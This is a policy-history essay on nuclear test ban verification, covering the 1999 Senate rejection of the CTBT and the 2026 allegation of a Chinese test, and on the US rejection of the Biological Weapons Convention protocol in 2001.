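President Clinton was the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, in September 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later. The treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", including the underground tests that the 1963 test ban had left out, and it has no end date. It enters into force only when 44 named countries, including the United States, have ratified it.

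### The monitoring network and the zero limit

Seismologists had spent twenty years preparing a monitoring system before governments agreed on the ban. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool their seismic records. Because the group did not negotiate, it could keep working while Washington was accusing Moscow of breaking the threshold treaty. It held worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991, and a third, begun in 1995, grew into the treaty's International Monitoring System.

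The planned system has 321 stations. Of these, 170 record seismic waves, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 detect sound in the oceans and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. Half of the air-sampling stations are also meant to detect xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground test days or weeks afterwards and that no earthquake or chemical blast would produce. The data go to the CTBTO in Vienna, the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, which shares them with the countries that have signed.

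A treaty member that suspects a test may ask for an on-site inspection covering up to 1,000 square kilometres. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve it, whereas an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless that treaty's council stops it. American negotiators had wanted inspections to be easier to obtain, but other governments, especially China's, resisted.

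The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States interprets it as a zero-yield ban, which allows experiments with plutonium and high explosives only if they do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Clinton chose this position in August 1995, after JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, reported that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing. In return for the support of the weapons laboratories and the military, he promised six safeguards. Their text is in the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

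| Safeguard | What the United States would do | Worry it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Run a "stockpile stewardship" programme of experiments to check existing weapons | Reliability |
| B | Keep modern laboratories that can attract scientists | Reliability |
| C | Stay able to resume testing | Reliability |
| D | Keep improving its monitoring of the treaty | Verification |
| E | Keep improving its intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes | Verification |
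| F | Be prepared to withdraw if the government could no longer certify a critical type of weapon | Reliability |

### The arsenal and the spread of the bomb

Republican opponents argued that American weapons would become unreliable without tests, that the treaty would not stop other countries from acquiring the bomb, and that nobody could verify it. Many of them cared most about reliability. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record (1999) for 6 October, six former defence secretaries, among them James Schlesinger and Caspar Weinberger, asked senators to focus on "one dominant, inescapable result" of ratification, a loss of confidence in American weapons.

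The secretaries reasoned that the radioactive material in a warhead decays and changes the parts around it, so engineers must eventually replace those parts. But suppliers go out of business and environmental rules forbid some of the old chemicals, so the replacements will differ from the originals. Without a test, nobody can be certain they work. About a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests to resolve problems that appeared after deployment. Stockpile stewardship, which relies heavily on computer simulation, would not be mature for ten years, and the secretaries doubted that anyone could trust it without tests to calibrate it.

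In the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, Daryl Kimball, who directed a coalition campaigning for the treaty, cited a 1996 study by the three weapons laboratories, which found that nuclear tests had discovered fewer than 1 per cent of the about 830 defects recorded in stockpiled weapons between 1958 and 1993. This is a good answer to Trent Lott, the Republican leader, who had claimed that tests were needed to find problems, but it does not address the secretaries' main worry, which was how to check the repairs. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, told senators that weapons remanufactured to their original specifications would be as good as new. The secretaries did not believe that exact copies would remain possible, and the evidence available in 1999 could not settle the question.

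The directors of the three laboratories had endorsed the treaty in 1998. At a hearing on 7 October 1999 they were more cautious and spoke of "uncharted waters". When Senator Carl Levin pressed them, they said they still supported the treaty if Congress fully funded the stewardship programme and the Senate adopted the six safeguards. They repeated this in writing the next day. Kimball suspected them of stressing the difficulties to protect their budgets, which is plausible, but the difficulties could still have been real.

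General John Vessey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went further than the secretaries. He wanted the United States to develop new nuclear weapons and to be free to test them, though rarely and at low yields, so better monitoring of other countries could not have changed his mind.

Vessey also doubted that a ban would hold back newcomers, because a country can build the simplest type of bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, without testing it. Schlesinger added that allies who lost confidence in American weapons might build their own. Supporters replied that a ban would make it much harder to develop the compact two-stage thermonuclear weapons that missiles carry most easily. Opponents who made Vessey's argument and also warned of hidden tests by newcomers seldom noticed that the argument, if correct, makes such tests less alarming, since a country that does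 not need to test gains less by testing in secret.

### The objection at its strongest

A ban on all tests is harder to verify than a limit of 150 kilotons, because even a very small explosion violates it. The 1999 dispute, unlike the threshold dispute, was about whether a test could be detected at all. William Cohen, Clinton's defence secretary and a supporter of the treaty, confirmed on 6 October that the United States would not be able to detect low-yield tests.

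C. Paul Robinson, who had represented the United States in the testing talks of the late 1980s and now ran the Sandia laboratory, told the Armed Services Committee that tests below a kiloton could be useful for certain designs and that monitoring was unlikely ever to become good enough to identify them all. If the United States kept strictly to zero while others tested up to the limit of detection, he said, it would be at "an intolerable disadvantage". His argument assumes only that some other government would cheat if it could do so safely and that the American government would not, so it does not depend on any particular accusation.

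Decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, strengthened the case that the treaty could not be verified. In 1966 the United States had tested the method by exploding a 380-ton nuclear device in the cavity that an earlier test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid rock. Albert Latter had calculated a factor of 300 in 1959, but a factor of 70 was enough to make a one-kiloton test resemble one of about 14 tons. A cheater would still have to dig a cavity whose volume grows with the yield, dispose of the rock without being seen by satellite and contain the radioactive gas.

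The intelligence agencies supplied the evidence most damaging to the treaty. On 5 October the Armed Services Committee heard classified testimony from CIA and Department of Energy laboratory experts. Its chairman, John Warner, told the Senate the next day that much of this information had emerged since Clinton signed the treaty. The agencies' last estimate of their ability to monitor a ban dated from 1997. They had now decided on their own initiative that they needed a new one, which would be ready around the end of the year. The press reported at the time that the CIA could not tell whether Russia was conducting small tests at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site.

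A senator could have concluded from the agencies' decision that the old estimate was no longer a safe basis for a vote in favour, and that a vote in October would come before the new one existed. Warner wanted to postpone the vote, but he also told the Senate that it should not ratify the treaty as long as there was "a reasonable doubt" about whether it was in the national interest. No monitoring system could remove all reasonable doubt about tests of a few tons, so a treaty banning every explosion would fail that standard however good its monitoring network was.

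### Whether undetected tests would matter

Cohen, Joint Chiefs chairman General Hugh Shelton, and Shelton's predecessor, John Shalikashvili, argued that tests too small for the United States to detect were not militarily significant. This was Harold Brown's "double bind" argument from the SALT debates, applied to testing.

Kimball explained that a two-stage weapon uses a fission explosion to ignite a much larger fusion explosion, and that tests with yields below a few hundred tons do not adequately show whether the whole device will perform. JASON had judged in 1995 that the smallest experiments would teach designers little of use for a new type of weapon.

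Robinson said that small tests would help with some designs, while Kimball said that they could not prove a new strategic warhead. Both can be right. An experienced nuclear power might use small tests to improve a low-yield battlefield weapon or to check an ageing one. The United States would have given up that advantage, but it would hardly change the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads. Kimball's reply therefore answers the fear that cheating would upset deterrence better than it answers the complaint that the treaty would bind honest governments more tightly than others.

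Kimball overstated how small a test could be detected. He wrote that the international network, American intelligence and civilian seismologists together could monitor tests of one ton or less. That may be true in a few closely watched places, but the CTBTO does not claim anything close to that sensitivity for its own network.

Warner also objected that inspections needed the approval of 30 countries, which he said made the promised right of inspection a fallacy. The rule was a real weakness, and the US government had itself wanted a less demanding one. This objection was easier to meet in principle, but changing the rule would have required renegotiating with every other signatory.

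### Twelve days in October

The treaty made no progress for two years. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, announced in January 1998 that he would not hold hearings on it until Clinton submitted the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and an agreement on missile defence, neither of which had anything to do with detecting nuclear tests.

In the spring of 1999 Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had helped lead the opposition to the chemical weapons treaty, quietly began counting votes against the test ban treaty with a few colleagues. They gave likely opponents briefing books and arranged meetings with weapons scientists and former defence secretaries. By Kyl's account, 34 senators, enough to defeat the treaty, had agreed to vote no by 14 September. He had 42 by the end of the month, before the hearings had begun.

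The Democrats did not know this. In July all 45 had asked Helms for hearings, and in September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to obstruct the Senate's routine business until the treaty came up. On 30 September Lott suddenly offered a vote within about a week. The Democrats accepted on 1 October after a little bargaining, although Clinton's staff had doubts. The Democrats feared that continued delay would kill the treaty as surely as defeat, and they had demanded a vote too loudly to refuse one.

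The agreement brought the vote forward to 12 October at the earliest and allowed each party only one amendment. Senators could not repeat the 1997 bargaining over the chemical weapons treaty in twelve days with one amendment per party, which suited opponents who did not want the test ban made acceptable. According to the Congressional Record (1999) for 13 October, Lott said that only the chemical treaty had recently had as much time on the floor. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, replied that the Senate had given the 1987 missile treaty 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor, and START I, a treaty on long-range missiles and bombers, 19 and five.

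Clinton learned within days that he would lose. On 11 October he asked in writing for a postponement but refused to rule out bringing the treaty back before he left office. Sixty-two senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter asking for a delay. Daschle then promised not to raise the treaty again before 2001 except in "extraordinary circumstances", and Lott tentatively agreed. But changing the schedule required the consent of every senator, and a small group including Kyl, Helms and Bob Smith of New Hampshire refused. Smith told the Senate on 12 October that a delay would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty, and that there was "no conservative victory in that".

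Senators could still have avoided a vote on the treaty by denying Lott the simple majority he needed to bring it back to the floor. But all 55 senators elected as Republicans voted with him, including the four who supported the treaty and the 24 who had signed the letter. The Senate then rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing* reported that the Senate had last rejected a major international treaty in 1920, when it refused for the second time to approve the Treaty of Versailles.

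### Who voted no

The 51 senators who voted against the treaty had different reasons. Kyl and his allies wanted to kill it. Kyl called it unverifiable and unenforceable, but also said that it endangered the nuclear deterrent and would not prevent proliferation. Smith argued similarly in the Congressional Record (1999) for 12 October. He said flatly that the treaty could not be verified, but that his most serious concern was the reliability of the arsenal. Perfect monitoring would have removed his verification objection, but not his concern about the arsenal or the political motive he stated when he refused a delay.

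Richard Lugar of Indiana opposed the treaty although he had no general dislike of arms control and had co-sponsored the programme that paid to dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. He complained that senators were squeezing a process of many months into a few days, and that many of them knew little about the treaty. He would have preferred a postponement, but he also said that, having weighed the treaty's likely consequences, he could not support ratification. A columnist who wanted the treaty defeated wrote that with Lugar opposed, other Republicans could vote no "without fear of serious domestic political repercussions".

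Other senators seem to have been undecided about the treaty itself. Chuck Hagel of Nebraska said that the Senate was "trapped in a political swamp" and voted no. Within days he and the Democrat Joseph Lieberman published an article saying they had not given up on a test ban. John McCain of Arizona said he had to vote against ratification "at this time". Warner told Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania, one of the four Republicans who supported the treaty, that the evidence was adequate for a vote either way. Specter reported this in Warner's presence, according to the Congressional Record (1999) for 8 October. Warner later introduced a bill for a commission to devise a better treaty.

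Only four Republicans voted for the treaty, so at least 20 of the 24 who signed the letter voted against it. If all 42 of Kyl's pledges held, only nine other senators voted no, so at least 11 of the signers had pledged to defeat a treaty they would have preferred not to vote on. The treaty got 48 of the 67 votes it needed. To pass it, supporters would have had to persuade nearly all of the signers who voted no, including Lugar and Warner, whose objections went beyond verification.

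Any attainable improvement in monitoring would probably not have changed the result in October 1999. It is harder to guess what would have happened with another year, better evidence and a bargain like that of 1997, and the small group that blocked the delay prevented this from being tested. Public opinion would not have been an obstacle, since polls found 70 to 80 per cent in favour of the treaty. That popularity gave opponents a reason to stress verification rather than oppose a test ban outright.

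### What better monitoring changed

After the vote, Clinton asked Shalikashvili to find out what it would take to win the Senate's approval, and Shalikashvili asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the technical questions. The Academy's panel included former heads of weapons laboratories. Its 2002 report, *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, concluded that the completed network could detect and identify explosions in hard rock down to about 100 tons anywhere in Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. Allowing for decoupling, it judged that nobody could confidently hide a test larger than one or two kilotons. The countries best able to conceal a small test were those with long experience of testing, such as Russia, but such tests would add little to the threat they already posed. Inexperienced countries would be worse at both hiding tests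 and learning from them.

The panel also compared the worst outcomes with and without a treaty, and concluded that secret testing under a ban was less dangerous to the United States than open testing by all countries. Opponents had usually judged the treaty against a standard of perfect compliance. A senator who made the panel's comparison instead would have had to ask how much the United States could detect without a treaty.

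A second Academy report, in 2012, found that seismic monitoring had improved substantially and that the United States was better able to maintain its weapons without testing than ten years earlier. It concluded that Russia and China would need several tests of more than a kiloton before they could rely on a truly new type of strategic weapon, and that a completed monitoring network and well-funded American intelligence would probably detect those tests even if the tester tried to hide them.

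North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, released less than a kiloton, and the unfinished network recorded it clearly at stations around the world. Two weeks later a station in northern Canada picked up xenon from it. The network has detected all six North Korean tests, the last in 2017. North Korea was not trying to hide them, so they show that the network can detect small explosions but are weaker evidence of whether it can catch a country that carefully hid its tests.

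The new evidence did persuade George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state. He said in 2009 that Republicans might have been right to vote against the treaty ten years earlier but would now be right to vote for it. Kyl drew the opposite lesson from the second North Korean test, in May 2009, after which the network's air samplers found no xenon that could confirm it. He pointed out in the *Wall Street Journal* that the system had missed this proof even though the North Koreans had announced the test, and he argued in the article's title that the United States needed to test nuclear weapons. President Obama promised that year to pursue ratification but never asked the Senate for a vote.

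Opponents have since relied mostly on the smallest tests, where monitoring has improved least and can never be perfect. In May 2019 General Robert Ashley, the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, said that Russia was probably not keeping its testing moratorium to zero yield, but he published no evidence. A group of former officials and experts who advise the treaty organisation in Vienna replied in CTBTO (2019) that all signatories understood the treaty to require zero yield. This answered the claim that Russia interpreted the treaty more loosely, but not the claim that it was cheating.

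### The alleged Chinese test

President Trump accused Russia and China of secret testing in late 2025, and both denied it. In Geneva on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had been preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

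Outsiders could check part of the claim because the accused country had signed the treaty, the date was public and the network had been running. The first response came the same day. According to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026), the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. This figure is more cautious than the Academy's 100 tons, perhaps because it has to hold for the whole world.

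Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. A station in Kazakhstan, 720 km from China's Lop Nor test site, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, Yeaw said the event was very unlikely to be anything but "a singular explosion" and did not match an earthquake or mining. He added that China had used decoupling to hide the explosion's size. Connecticut Public (2026) reported that his only explanation for why Beijing would take the risk was that countries do not do such things without expecting a significant gain.

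Floyd (2026) answered that the station had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, both far below 500 tonnes, and that nobody could establish their cause with confidence from these data alone. He gave positions nearly 60 km apart. Both are more than 100 km from the test site, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese research institute. But only one station had detected the events, so the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR thought it impossible to locate them exactly. NORSAR estimated that they were equivalent to 3 to 15 tonnes, found nothing in the signals specific to an explosion, and did not rule out small earthquakes.

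Decoupling makes the American claim consistent with these figures. If a cavity weakened the signal by a factor of 70, as in Mississippi, an apparent 3 to 15 tonnes would mean a real explosion of roughly 200 to 1,000 tonnes, which fits DiNanno's "hundreds of tons". But the same multiplication would make any small tremor near Lop Nor a possible nuclear test, so it is not evidence that there was one. Yeaw said he had looked at additional data, which might settle the matter if they include satellite pictures or intercepted messages, but the government has not published them. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, left open whether a test had stayed below the network's threshold, analysts in Vienna had missed it, or nothing had happened.

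The allegation supports Robinson's 1999 warning in one respect. A test of a few hundred tons in a cavity could escape confident identification even with the network more than 90 per cent complete. Floyd acknowledged in April 2026 that his organisation was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, Rudaw reported. The allegation does not show that China gained anything important, which was the other half of the argument in 1999.

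The United States is also trying to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026 its nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives underground for this purpose, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled test. Under Safeguard D, the government promised research of this kind as one of the conditions of joining the treaty, and it is doing the research without having joined.

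A visit to the site would be the best way to settle a case like this, because inspectors could look for a cavity, fresh drilling and traces of radioactive gas. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a CTBTO mock inspection in Namibia in 2026, according to *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, Chernenko's interview with Floyd for the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. Real inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force, much as the exchange of yield data under the threshold treaty had to wait for Senate approval.

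American ratification alone would not bring inspectors to Lop Nor, because the treaty lacks ratification from nine of the 44 required countries. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. China says the accusation is an excuse for the United States to resume testing. It could help disprove the accusation by ratifying the treaty and inviting inspectors, but it has done neither.

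## The US rejection of the Biological Weapons Convention protocol, 2001

In 2001 the US government used the verification objection to reject a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and it said that no change to the text would help. Almost every other negotiating country was willing to work on the draft. The objection has a stronger technical basis for biological weapons than for nuclear tests, missiles or chemical weapons. An underground nuclear test shakes the ground, and a plant that makes nerve agent needs equipment that withstands corrosive and poisonous ingredients, but a biological weapons programme may leave no such sign.

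### Why a ban on germs is hard to police

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins for hostile purposes. It allows the same work for peaceful purposes and encourages countries to share it, so whether growing anthrax is legal depends on the purpose. Edward Lacey, a senior State Department official for verification, told a House subcommittee on 10 July 2001 that judging intent usually takes information from people who know what a programme is for (International Information Programs, *U.S. Official Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention Protocol*, 2001).

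Lacey also pointed out that a useful chemical arsenal requires many tons of agent, but a comparable biological one requires only pounds. The equipment to make it fits in a small space inside an ordinary building, and brewers, yoghurt makers and university laboratories own equipment that could serve. A country may not even need a stockpile, according to Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the US delegation to the protocol talks until February 2001. In *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004), he wrote that a government could keep starter cultures, take over a legitimate factory when it decided to attack, and grow substantial amounts of agent within days. An inspector who had visited a week earlier would have found a legitimate vaccine plant.

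The convention does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. CBS News' *U.S. Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Pact* said inspections were left out because nobody at the time seriously thought anyone would try to use germ warfare. The United States also had little to lose by signing, because President Nixon had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969.

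The Soviet Union joined the convention but ran a massive secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax broke out near one of its illegal facilities, in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the weapons work there in 1992. By then the victors of the 1991 Gulf War had uncovered an Iraqi programme too. Lacey cited both countries as proof that national intelligence could catch cheats where international inspectors could not. The Soviet example only weakly supports relying on intelligence alone, since suspicion about Sverdlovsk went unresolved for 13 years.

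### From VEREX to the chairman's text

In 1986 the convention's members agreed to exchange information every year about their biodefence programmes and highest-security laboratories. At a review conference in 1991 many members wanted to negotiate verification measures as well. The United States blocked this, arguing that no international body could verify the convention, but agreed to let a group of scientific experts, known as VEREX, study the question.

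People disagree about what VEREX found. Ward calls its results vague and inconclusive. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, an environmental scientist who chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, was a leading supporter of the protocol. She writes in *Allergic Reaction* that VEREX concluded that measures were available to strengthen the convention. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a measure can make cheating harder without revealing who is cheating.

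The Clinton administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verification, but thought that a protocol could still deter violations by making biological work more open. In September 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, in which all members of the convention could negotiate a legally binding protocol. The group worked by consensus, and each bloc of countries had insisted on its own subject in the mandate. Western governments wanted measures to promote compliance, Russia demanded definitions of the convention's terms, and the Non-Aligned Movement of developing countries, joined in these talks by China, wanted trade and scientific cooperation.

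After six years, the group had a 343-page draft with disputed passages in brackets. On 30 March 2001, its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered a 218-page compromise, known as the chairman's text or composite text. The table lists its main measures alongside the objections Lacey raised in July.

| Measure | What members would have to do | Lacey's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Report each year on biodefence, high-security laboratories, work with listed germs and toxins, and microbe production plants | Covers a small fraction of capable sites; a cheat would leave his site out or hide the work inside a legitimate one |
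| Randomly selected visits | Admit inspectors to some declared sites | Reaches few sites; staff could easily conceal or clean up illegal work |
| Clarification visits | Answer doubts about a declaration, including sites it may have left out | Not discussed |
| Challenge investigations | Admit inspectors to a suspected site, or to the scene of an alleged attack or suspicious outbreak | Delay allows a clean-up, and managed access can hide the rest |

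Lacey acknowledged that challenge investigations could help deter cheating and that the Clinton administration had aimed only at greater openness, but he declined to comment on how much openness the text achieved or what it was worth. Brugger's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time* reports that a colleague, Owen James Sheaks, had limited his written testimony in the same way in June. Both officials were judging the protocol against a goal their government had not been pursuing.

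### Mahley's statement

Donald Mahley, who led the US delegation, had also chaired the new Bush administration's review of the protocol. The *New York Times* reported in May that the review had found 38 problems and recommended rejection. The United States would not state its position, and its delegates said almost nothing during the spring session in Geneva. On 25 July, in a long speech, Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States rejected the protocol. The Washington File printed the speech as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

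The US argument that the protocol could not verify compliance rested on the number of sites involved. The United States alone had thousands of sites relevant to the convention, possibly tens of thousands, and they changed often, so no list of them could stay accurate. The negotiators had copied the method of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which depends on a complete list. Only a limited number of plants can make the ingredients of chemical weapons, so an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself, whereas undeclared biology laboratories are normal. Under the protocol, countries would declare an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. If visits were allocated by the amount of biological work in each country, most would go to countries unlikely to be making weapons.

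Besides criticising the draft, Mahley said that US officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible, which most countries would probably have refused, and had concluded that even these would not give useful, accurate or complete information.

The rest of his case concerned the harm the protocol might do. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country at the talks, and he said the draft did not protect it well enough. He described a dilemma much like the one in Coe and Vaynman's model. If countries had to declare little about biodefence, a cheat could hide weapons work in places that nobody had to declare. If they had to declare everything, the risk to American secrets became "truly unbearable". Two weeks earlier he had told the House subcommittee that publishing details of the programme could give a terrorist or hostile state "a roadmap to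 exploit our vulnerabilities", in testimony printed in International Information Programs' *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

Mahley warned that a visitor to a company's plant could learn a great deal without reading any documents. The plant's capacity indicates the size of the company's market, and the arrangement of its equipment may be what makes it efficient. The company could use the protocol's safeguards to hide such details, but this might make it look guilty, and a competitor or hostile government could exploit the suspicion.

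He also had objections that had little to do with inspectors. He thought some provisions would prevent Senate ratification, but he did not list them because, he said, the delegates had heard them many times. The Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty in 1999 made this concern credible. Some countries also wanted to abolish the Australia Group, an arrangement among about 30 governments to coordinate limits on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. Others wanted to define the convention's terms or restrict investigations of disease outbreaks.

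Mahley concluded that the United States could not support the text "even with changes", and that further drafting would not produce one it could accept. An unnamed senior official gave reporters in Washington the same verdict, saying that the protocol had "zero benefits" and posed serious risks to biodefence, company secrets and export controls (Kellerhals, 2001, *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*).

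That calculation depends mostly on the claim about verification. If the protocol had no benefits, even a small risk was reason enough to refuse it. But administration officials had described some benefits. Lacey had said that challenge investigations could deter cheating. Mahley complained in the same speech about attempts to restrict outbreak investigations, which he considered an important capability for any protocol, and the chairman's text included these investigations.

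The claim that visitors would learn almost nothing at a guilty site also seems to contradict the claim that they would learn too much at an innocent one. Mahley's partial answer was that a weapons maker has to hide a few kilograms of material and some records, while a drug company cannot hide the size of its factory. But this explains the harm visits might do to companies better than the claimed danger to biodefence, because governments could also put away documents before visitors arrived.

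### The case for transparency

Supporters of the protocol agreed that it would not provide effective verification in the American sense, and said nobody had claimed it would. Rosenberg quoted Mahley himself, who had told Congress in September 2000 that the United States had never judged that the protocol would make the convention effectively verifiable. The United States sought greater openness, which could "complicate the efforts of countries to cheat". Mahley had also written that the effect on American facilities "should be manageable", because inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention had shown that confidential information could be protected.

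The chairman's text, which appeared six months after Mahley's testimony, was less intrusive than the chemical treaty he had praised. It required no routine inspections, allowed sampling only in a challenge, and let the host control access during visits. Mahley could still have decided that the text was worse than he had hoped, but in that case changes to it might have helped.

Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, made the argument for deterrence. A government that wants biological weapons would ideally hide them in a commercial plant, which gives it an excuse to buy equipment and materials. If it had to declare the plant, inspectors might visit and notice things that did not fit, so it would have to move the work to a secret site and lose its cover story. According to Rosenberg, the protocol was meant to raise suspicions that governments could then investigate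 with their own intelligence, not to find "the smoking gun".

The two sides could draw opposite conclusions from the same figures. Suppose a country has 10,000 capable sites and declares 100 of them, and inspectors visit five of the declared sites a year, chosen at random. If the illegal work could be at any of the 10,000, the chance of a visit in a given year is one in 2,000, and Mahley was right that this deters nobody. If the work is at a declared plant, the chance is one in 20 each year, or about 40 per cent over ten years, though the inspectors would still have to notice something. MacEachin argued that a cautious government would not take that chance, but he also said it would then go underground, where Lacey thought only intelligence could find it. Whether the protocol would have been worth having therefore depends on how much a cheat loses by giving up commercial cover, and neither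 side offered evidence about that.

Supporters of the protocol could cite some practical experience. Other countries, mostly American allies, had reported 12 trial visits, and all of these countries had concluded that visits would increase confidence and could be carried out without exposing secrets. The United States had reported none. The UN inspectors in Iraq had been good at spotting sites whose equipment did not match their stated purpose, although proving a violation was harder. The Iraq inspections are weaker evidence, because Iraq had just lost a war and the inspectors had powers that no country would have accepted in the protocol. The trial visits are also limited as evidence, because governments that wanted the protocol ran them at sites with nothing to hide.

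Rosenberg's most damaging charge was that the United States had itself weakened the text. She said American negotiators had insisted on limits to what countries must declare about biodefence, had opposed declaring production plants other than those for vaccines, and had changed the stated purpose of random visits from confirming that declarations were accurate to "increasing confidence" in their consistency. Rosenberg was campaigning for the protocol, but people on the other side confirm part of her account. Mahley said in his speech that the biodefence provisions included elements the United States had demanded. Ward, who opposed the protocol, wrote that Washington supported random visits only to increase openness, not to confirm declarations. American officials were therefore criticising selective declarations and weak visits that their own delegation had helped to create.

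Other governments accepted that the protocol would be imperfect. According to Rissanen (2001), in *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*, Brazil said no treaty could be "absolutely fool-proof", and Australia said absolute verification was not available but the protocol would make it harder for countries seeking such weapons. The European Union said it disagreed with the American view that nothing could make the text acceptable.

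Secretary of State Colin Powell claimed that the Clinton administration would probably have come to the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's biological weapons policy at the White House, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol, Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Neither claim can be proved. Ward describes American agencies as sharply divided from 1995 to 2000, and Rosenberg blames mid-level officials for a near deadlock that Clinton did not break. The doubts about verification predated the Bush administration, but Clinton's had responded to them by asking for less from a protocol, whereas Bush's treated them as a reason to refuse one.

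### Trade secrets and secret defence projects

American drug and biotechnology companies worried most about their microbial strains, because a few stolen cells can be grown into the product itself, while a stolen chemical sample reveals a formula. The chairman's text largely addressed this fear by exempting most pharmaceutical plants from declaration and not letting visitors take samples. The companies were also used to inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration and by foreign countries that import American medicines.

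Rosenberg thought that officials had encouraged the industry's criticism and then used it to hide concerns they did not want to discuss. In mid-2001 the industry's associations avoided taking a public position on the text. European drug companies, some of them part of the same multinational groups, had helped their governments shape policies that supported the protocol. The industry had interests to protect, but there is little sign that it forced the decision in July.

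On 4 September 2001, the *New York Times* described three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a small bomb modelled on a Soviet germ weapon. The Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment bought on the open market, and the plant made only harmless microbes. The Pentagon's intelligence agency was planning to reproduce an altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported creating, in order to test the American vaccine against it. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal. According to the newspaper, administration officials also said the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol.

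The Nevada plant supported Mahley's technical argument by showing that such a facility could be built with ordinary commercial equipment. He might also have been protecting the projects themselves. Defensive research on a weapon can require making some of it, and an outsider can tell such research from a weapons programme only by knowing its purpose. Washington would hardly have accepted Iran's word that similar work was defensive. Under the protocol, other countries might have asked the United States to support its own explanation with evidence it did not want to show.

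The US was therefore probably sincere in objecting that the protocol would expose its biodefence programme, and this concern was probably a stronger motive than the emphasis on detection suggests. Better verification could not have met this objection, because it would have exposed more of the programme.

### Whether the talks would have failed anyway

Ward argued that the United States took the blame for a failure that other governments had made inevitable. The talks included countries that Washington suspected of breaking the convention, above all Russia, and he thought their proposals were designed to protect illegal work.

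Russia wanted the protocol to define more than a dozen of the convention's terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had violated the convention because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted to set quantities of each agent below which a site would be presumed innocent. This would have replaced the test of intent with a number, even though pounds of germs can be enough for a weapon. At first Russia wanted only the Security Council, where it has a veto, to be able to authorise an investigation. Later it proposed barring investigators from considering evidence from defectors, and it opposed investigating suspicious outbreaks such as the one at Sverdlovsk.

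Some developing countries wanted visits that offered technical assistance to take priority over random inspections, so that a busy year could pass with no random inspections. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to replace national export controls. Under their proposal, a supplier would have to grant a licence if the buyer promised to use the goods peacefully. If the supplier refused, a panel of experts could overrule it unless the supplier showed that the buyer was making weapons, which would often mean revealing secret intelligence. Their draft would also have ended the Australia Group.

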